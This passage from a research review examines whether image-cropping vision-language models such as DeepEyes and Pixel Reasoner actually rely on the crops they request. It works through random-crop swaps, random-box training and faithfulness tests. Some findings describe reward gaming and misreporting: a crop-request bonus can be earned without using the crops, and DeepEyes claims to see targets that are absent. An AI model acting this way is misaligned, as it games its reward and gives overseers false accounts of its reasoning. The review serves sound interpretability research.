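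A model may also stop using crops altogether. At the start of training it is better at reasoning in text than at using crops, so rewarding correct answers favours text. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) calls this a "learning trap" and adds a bonus for requesting crops. With the bonus, the model's use of crops fell for the first 50 steps, then levelled off for about 150 before the model began to benefit from them. Because the bonus is for requesting crops, a model can earn it without using them.

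### Training on the wrong boxes

The 2020 control would be easy to repeat with these models by training one version to mark the annotated region before each answer and another to mark a random region. There seems to be no published experiment of exactly this kind, so it is unclear whether the accuracy gains from marking regions first depend on marking the right ones.

The closest experiment uses medical images. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions from two radiology datasets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. They trained one version only on the answers. They also trained two others on separate prompts such as "Locate the liver," one with correct boxes and the other with boxes shuffled so that they contained no information about where the organ was.

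The table gives results on SLAKE, using 418 prompts to test localisation and 1,061 questions to test answers. Closed questions have a yes/no or one-word answer, and open questions ask for a description.

| Training | Average IoU | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 37.2% | 64.6% |
| Answers only, first run | no boxes | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Answers only, second run | no boxes | 83.0% | 80.1% |
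| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 83.0% | 78.4% |

Correct boxes greatly improved localisation. Nearly half of the images in the localisation test also appeared in training, but the IoU was still 0.36 on new ones. The correct boxes made no clear difference to the answers. Compared with shuffled boxes, they raised the score on open questions by 2.7 points and lowered it on closed questions by 1.3. The two runs trained only on answers differed from each other by about three points on both kinds of question, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On VQA-RAD, the model trained with shuffled boxes scored slightly higher on both kinds.

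As with HINT and SCR, the answer scores did not depend on the choice of regions. But in the 2020 experiments, training with random regions improved the scores, while here training on answers alone produced the whole gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to localise without learning to answer, and vice versa. As they say, this is good news for anyone who wants both, but it also means that drawing a correct box is poor evidence of how a model answers.

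The experiment is a weaker test of marking regions before answering, because the model learned to draw boxes and to answer questions in separate prompts, and little in its training linked the two. A model that writes a box just before its answer might learn to depend more on the box, and wrong boxes would then do more harm.

As a control, *GUI-G²* (2025) replaced the proper reward with random numbers when training models to locate buttons and other elements on a screen. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps, or from 88.6% to 84.5% when the random reward was all or nothing. Random rewards therefore do not teach localisation. The task was only localisation, so the experiment does not test whether better boxes lead to better answers.

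### Why a crop can raise accuracy

A system that crops images may answer more questions correctly because it relies on the region it marked, but two other effects could produce the same gain.

A crop can supply more pixels. If a model shrinks a photograph from 8,000 pixels across to 2,000, a sign 80 pixels wide shrinks to 20 and may be unreadable. A crop from the original restores the missing detail. The model does rely on the region, but the improvement comes from resolution, and a model with a larger input might do as well without marking anything. The crop also removes competing objects, as *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) notes in a study of scenes with many similar objects. The study reports that selecting the right region can help a great deal, but acknowledges that its crops do not separate the effect of fewer distractors from that of better localisation and recognition.

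The other possibility is that training on thousands of difficult visual questions makes the model better at reading images in general, whether or not it crops them. Longer written reasoning may also help.

Even a correct crop can lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave four commercial models a crop of the annotated organ in place of the full image, on 589 questions about anatomy. Accuracy on the closed questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.5, from 78.3% to 66.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 72.7% to 64.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by about one point for GPT-5.1. The researchers attribute this to lost context, which seems likely because some of the questions are about position and size, and these are hard to judge from the crop alone. They did not test a crop of the same size from elsewhere or one with a wider margin, so the unfamiliar appearance of a cropped scan may also have contributed.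 DeepEyes and similar systems avoid losing context by keeping the full image alongside the crop.

### How much of the gain comes from general training

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training separately from the effect of cropping. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to use a crop tool, rewarding only correct answers. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six sets of questions about small details in large images.

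The change in accuracy with the tool equals the change without it plus the change in the tool's advantage. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 72% with the tool and from 60% to 70% without it, ten of the twelve points come from general improvement and two from the tool.

By this accounting, general improvement made up 70% of the change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. These percentages are shares of the total movement throughout training, with decreases counted as positive amounts. Qwen3-VL had learned to crop before the experiment, and the tool's advantage shrank during training, so the remaining 22% was not a contribution to its improvement.

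To test whether the general improvement was a by-product of practising with crops, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without any tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% when trained this way, compared with 63.6% when trained with cropping. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% without the tool and 68.1% with it. Practice with crops evidently isn't necessary for the general improvement.

The tool did correct some answers, and most of these corrections made sense. Two doctoral students and a Gemini model examined 269 questions that the trained models got right only after cropping. They agreed that the crop had helped in the way a person would expect in 93.0% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after cropping. The crop was in the wrong place in 52 of them and contained enough evidence to answer in another 37.

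Other work also suggests this. According to *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026), an ablation of DeepEyes had already shown strong gains from training with written reasoning alone. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) reports that, across 13 benchmarks, a model trained to work without the zoom tool outperformed most systems that use one.

### Training with the request but without the crop

A more radical experiment removes the returned image during training as well as testing. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples in which a model reasons about where to look, requests a crop and continues. In their version, TextCall, the model writes the same kind of request but receives only a note that the image has been skipped. Because the model never receives crops in training, their absence during testing is not a new condition.

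The average covers six benchmarks, including V\*, which has 191 questions.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V\* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with crops | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained without returned crops (TextCall) | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Untrained, with the crop tool | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |

(The averages for the untrained model are calculated from the published scores.)

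Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a crop request is its text, which states where to look and what to find. The equal scores show that this training did not depend on the returned pixels. But the last row weakens their conclusion about where the gain comes from, because the untrained model scored higher than either trained version when it answered directly. Training mostly reversed the drop in score caused by asking an untrained model to use tools. It produced no gain over direct answers that the crops or the text could explain.

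The researchers also tested the effect of removing each part of the request, using a smaller training set of 9,500 examples. The average score on three benchmarks was 73.1% with both the reasoning and the coordinates, 66.3% without the coordinates, and 61.8% without the reasoning. The coordinates therefore seem to matter even when no crop is returned, perhaps because writing them helps the model find the region in the full image. However, the researchers did not train on wrong coordinates, which would have tested whether the location matters or whether writing any coordinates is enough. They used one base model and one training run per version.

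### Replacing the crop at test time

If a model's answer depends on the crop it requests, a crop from the wrong place should change the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this on six open models by replacing each requested crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image. The table gives accuracy on V\*.

| Model | Answering directly | With its own crops | With random crops | Ran out of requests with random crops |
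|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

DeepEyes scored practically the same whether the crop was right, wrong or absent. Thyme and Pixel Reasoner also changed little on V\*, although Pixel Reasoner lost 15 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. V\* has only 191 questions, so a difference of two points is about four questions.

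The other three models clearly react to what the crop contains. They often detected that it did not match their request and tried again, in many cases until they reached the limit without answering. Even when Wang and colleagues then forced an answer, accuracy stayed well below accuracy with proper crops.

These large drops exaggerate how much the crops help, though. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored more than 50 points below its own direct answers, so the wrong crops disrupted the model as well as removing useful evidence. Its 6.9-point gain from cropping is a better measure of the benefit.

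To isolate single crops, Wang and colleagues stopped the model after a request and compared the effect of the real crop with that of a random one, keeping all the text before it the same. They measured the gap $g$ between the probability of the correct option and that of the most likely wrong option:

$$\text{effect of the crop's content} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}}.$$

For DeepEyes, the real crop raised the gap by 0.412 on average and the random crop raised it by 0.359, so the crop's content accounts for only 0.053. Most of the rise seems to come from requesting a crop and receiving one, regardless of what it shows. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop raised the gap by 0.200 and the random crop by 0.001, so nearly all of the effect came from the crop's content.

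Even so, 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests came when the gap was already above 0.95, and those crops had almost no effect. In the remaining cases, the crop's content raised the gap by 0.55. This model uses crops when the answer is uncertain, but it often requests them unnecessarily. An unchanged answer after a swapped crop can therefore mean either that the model ignores crops or that the full image was already enough to produce the answer.

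*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) used a milder intervention on V\*. It masked only the annotated evidence inside each crop, leaving the location, size and surroundings the same. It also tested noise and crops from wrong regions. All three had relatively small effects on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. Shao and colleagues cite a loss of 0.52 points on V\* from the noise, or one question.

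Another check is to compare answers before and after the crop. *SIEVES* (2026) replayed 36,547 stored responses from Pixel Reasoner and found that 17% already contained an answer before the first crop. Among those that could be compared, the answer later changed in 16%. The other 84% did not need the crop, but they are not a representative sample, since a model that answers early is probably confident.

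Stronger models may rely on crops more when the image requires it. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on crowded scenes where the evidence is hard to find. With random crops they scored 23.67% and 25.67%, better than with no tool but worse than with the crops they had requested. Blurring the returned crops also removed much of the benefit, although their general content was still recognisable. The request alone cannot easily explain this, because the text and location stayed the same and only fine detail was lost. This is good evidence that the models rely on the crop, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from seeing the right region or from having more pixels.

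### Whether the model describes the crop correctly

These models write about what they see, so researchers can also check those descriptions. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop on V\* questions with either one centred on the target or one without it, then recorded whether the model's next statement was correct. One of the models, CodeV, was trained with a reward for cropping the right region.

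| Model | Target absent, but the model reports seeing it | Target present, but the model reports not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes answers that the target is visible almost regardless of what the crop contains, and CodeV almost always answers that it is missing. Rewarding CodeV for choosing the right region did not teach it to recognise what was in the region, much as attention alignment did not ensure that UpDn's later layers used the attended object.

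Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training of DeepEyes to see how this develops. During training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and its false reports of seeing the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suggest that as the model gets better at answering from the full image, it can ignore more of the crops and still earn the reward.

Their remedy uses the boxes to choose training questions, rather than to reward the model for matching them. For each question, the current model answers several times from the full image and several times with the correct crop added. The question stays in training only if the crop raises accuracy by some minimum amount. If the model is right three times out of ten without the crop and eight times with it, the question is useful. If it is right nine times without the crop and ten with it, the model could easily learn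 to ignore the crop. The selected questions change as the model improves.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An object-finding model, SAM3, supplies the boxes, and another model writes the questions. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 90.1% on V\* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, a test that uses very large images. FaithTwI also described crops far more accurately than the other models.

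Practice probably explains part of that second result. The training data include images in which the researchers had hidden the target, and the model was rewarded for saying that the question could not be answered. This is close to what the crop test measures. Similarly, VisFIS trained UpDn on images with missing objects before FPVG tested it by removing objects. To stop the model from treating any edited image as unanswerable, Zhao and colleagues added images with the same edit in an irrelevant place, where the original answer was still correct. The model therefore had to learn whether the evidence was visible, which is more useful than recognising an edit. A correct description still does not guarantee that the final answer depends on the crop, since the model can see the full image throughout.
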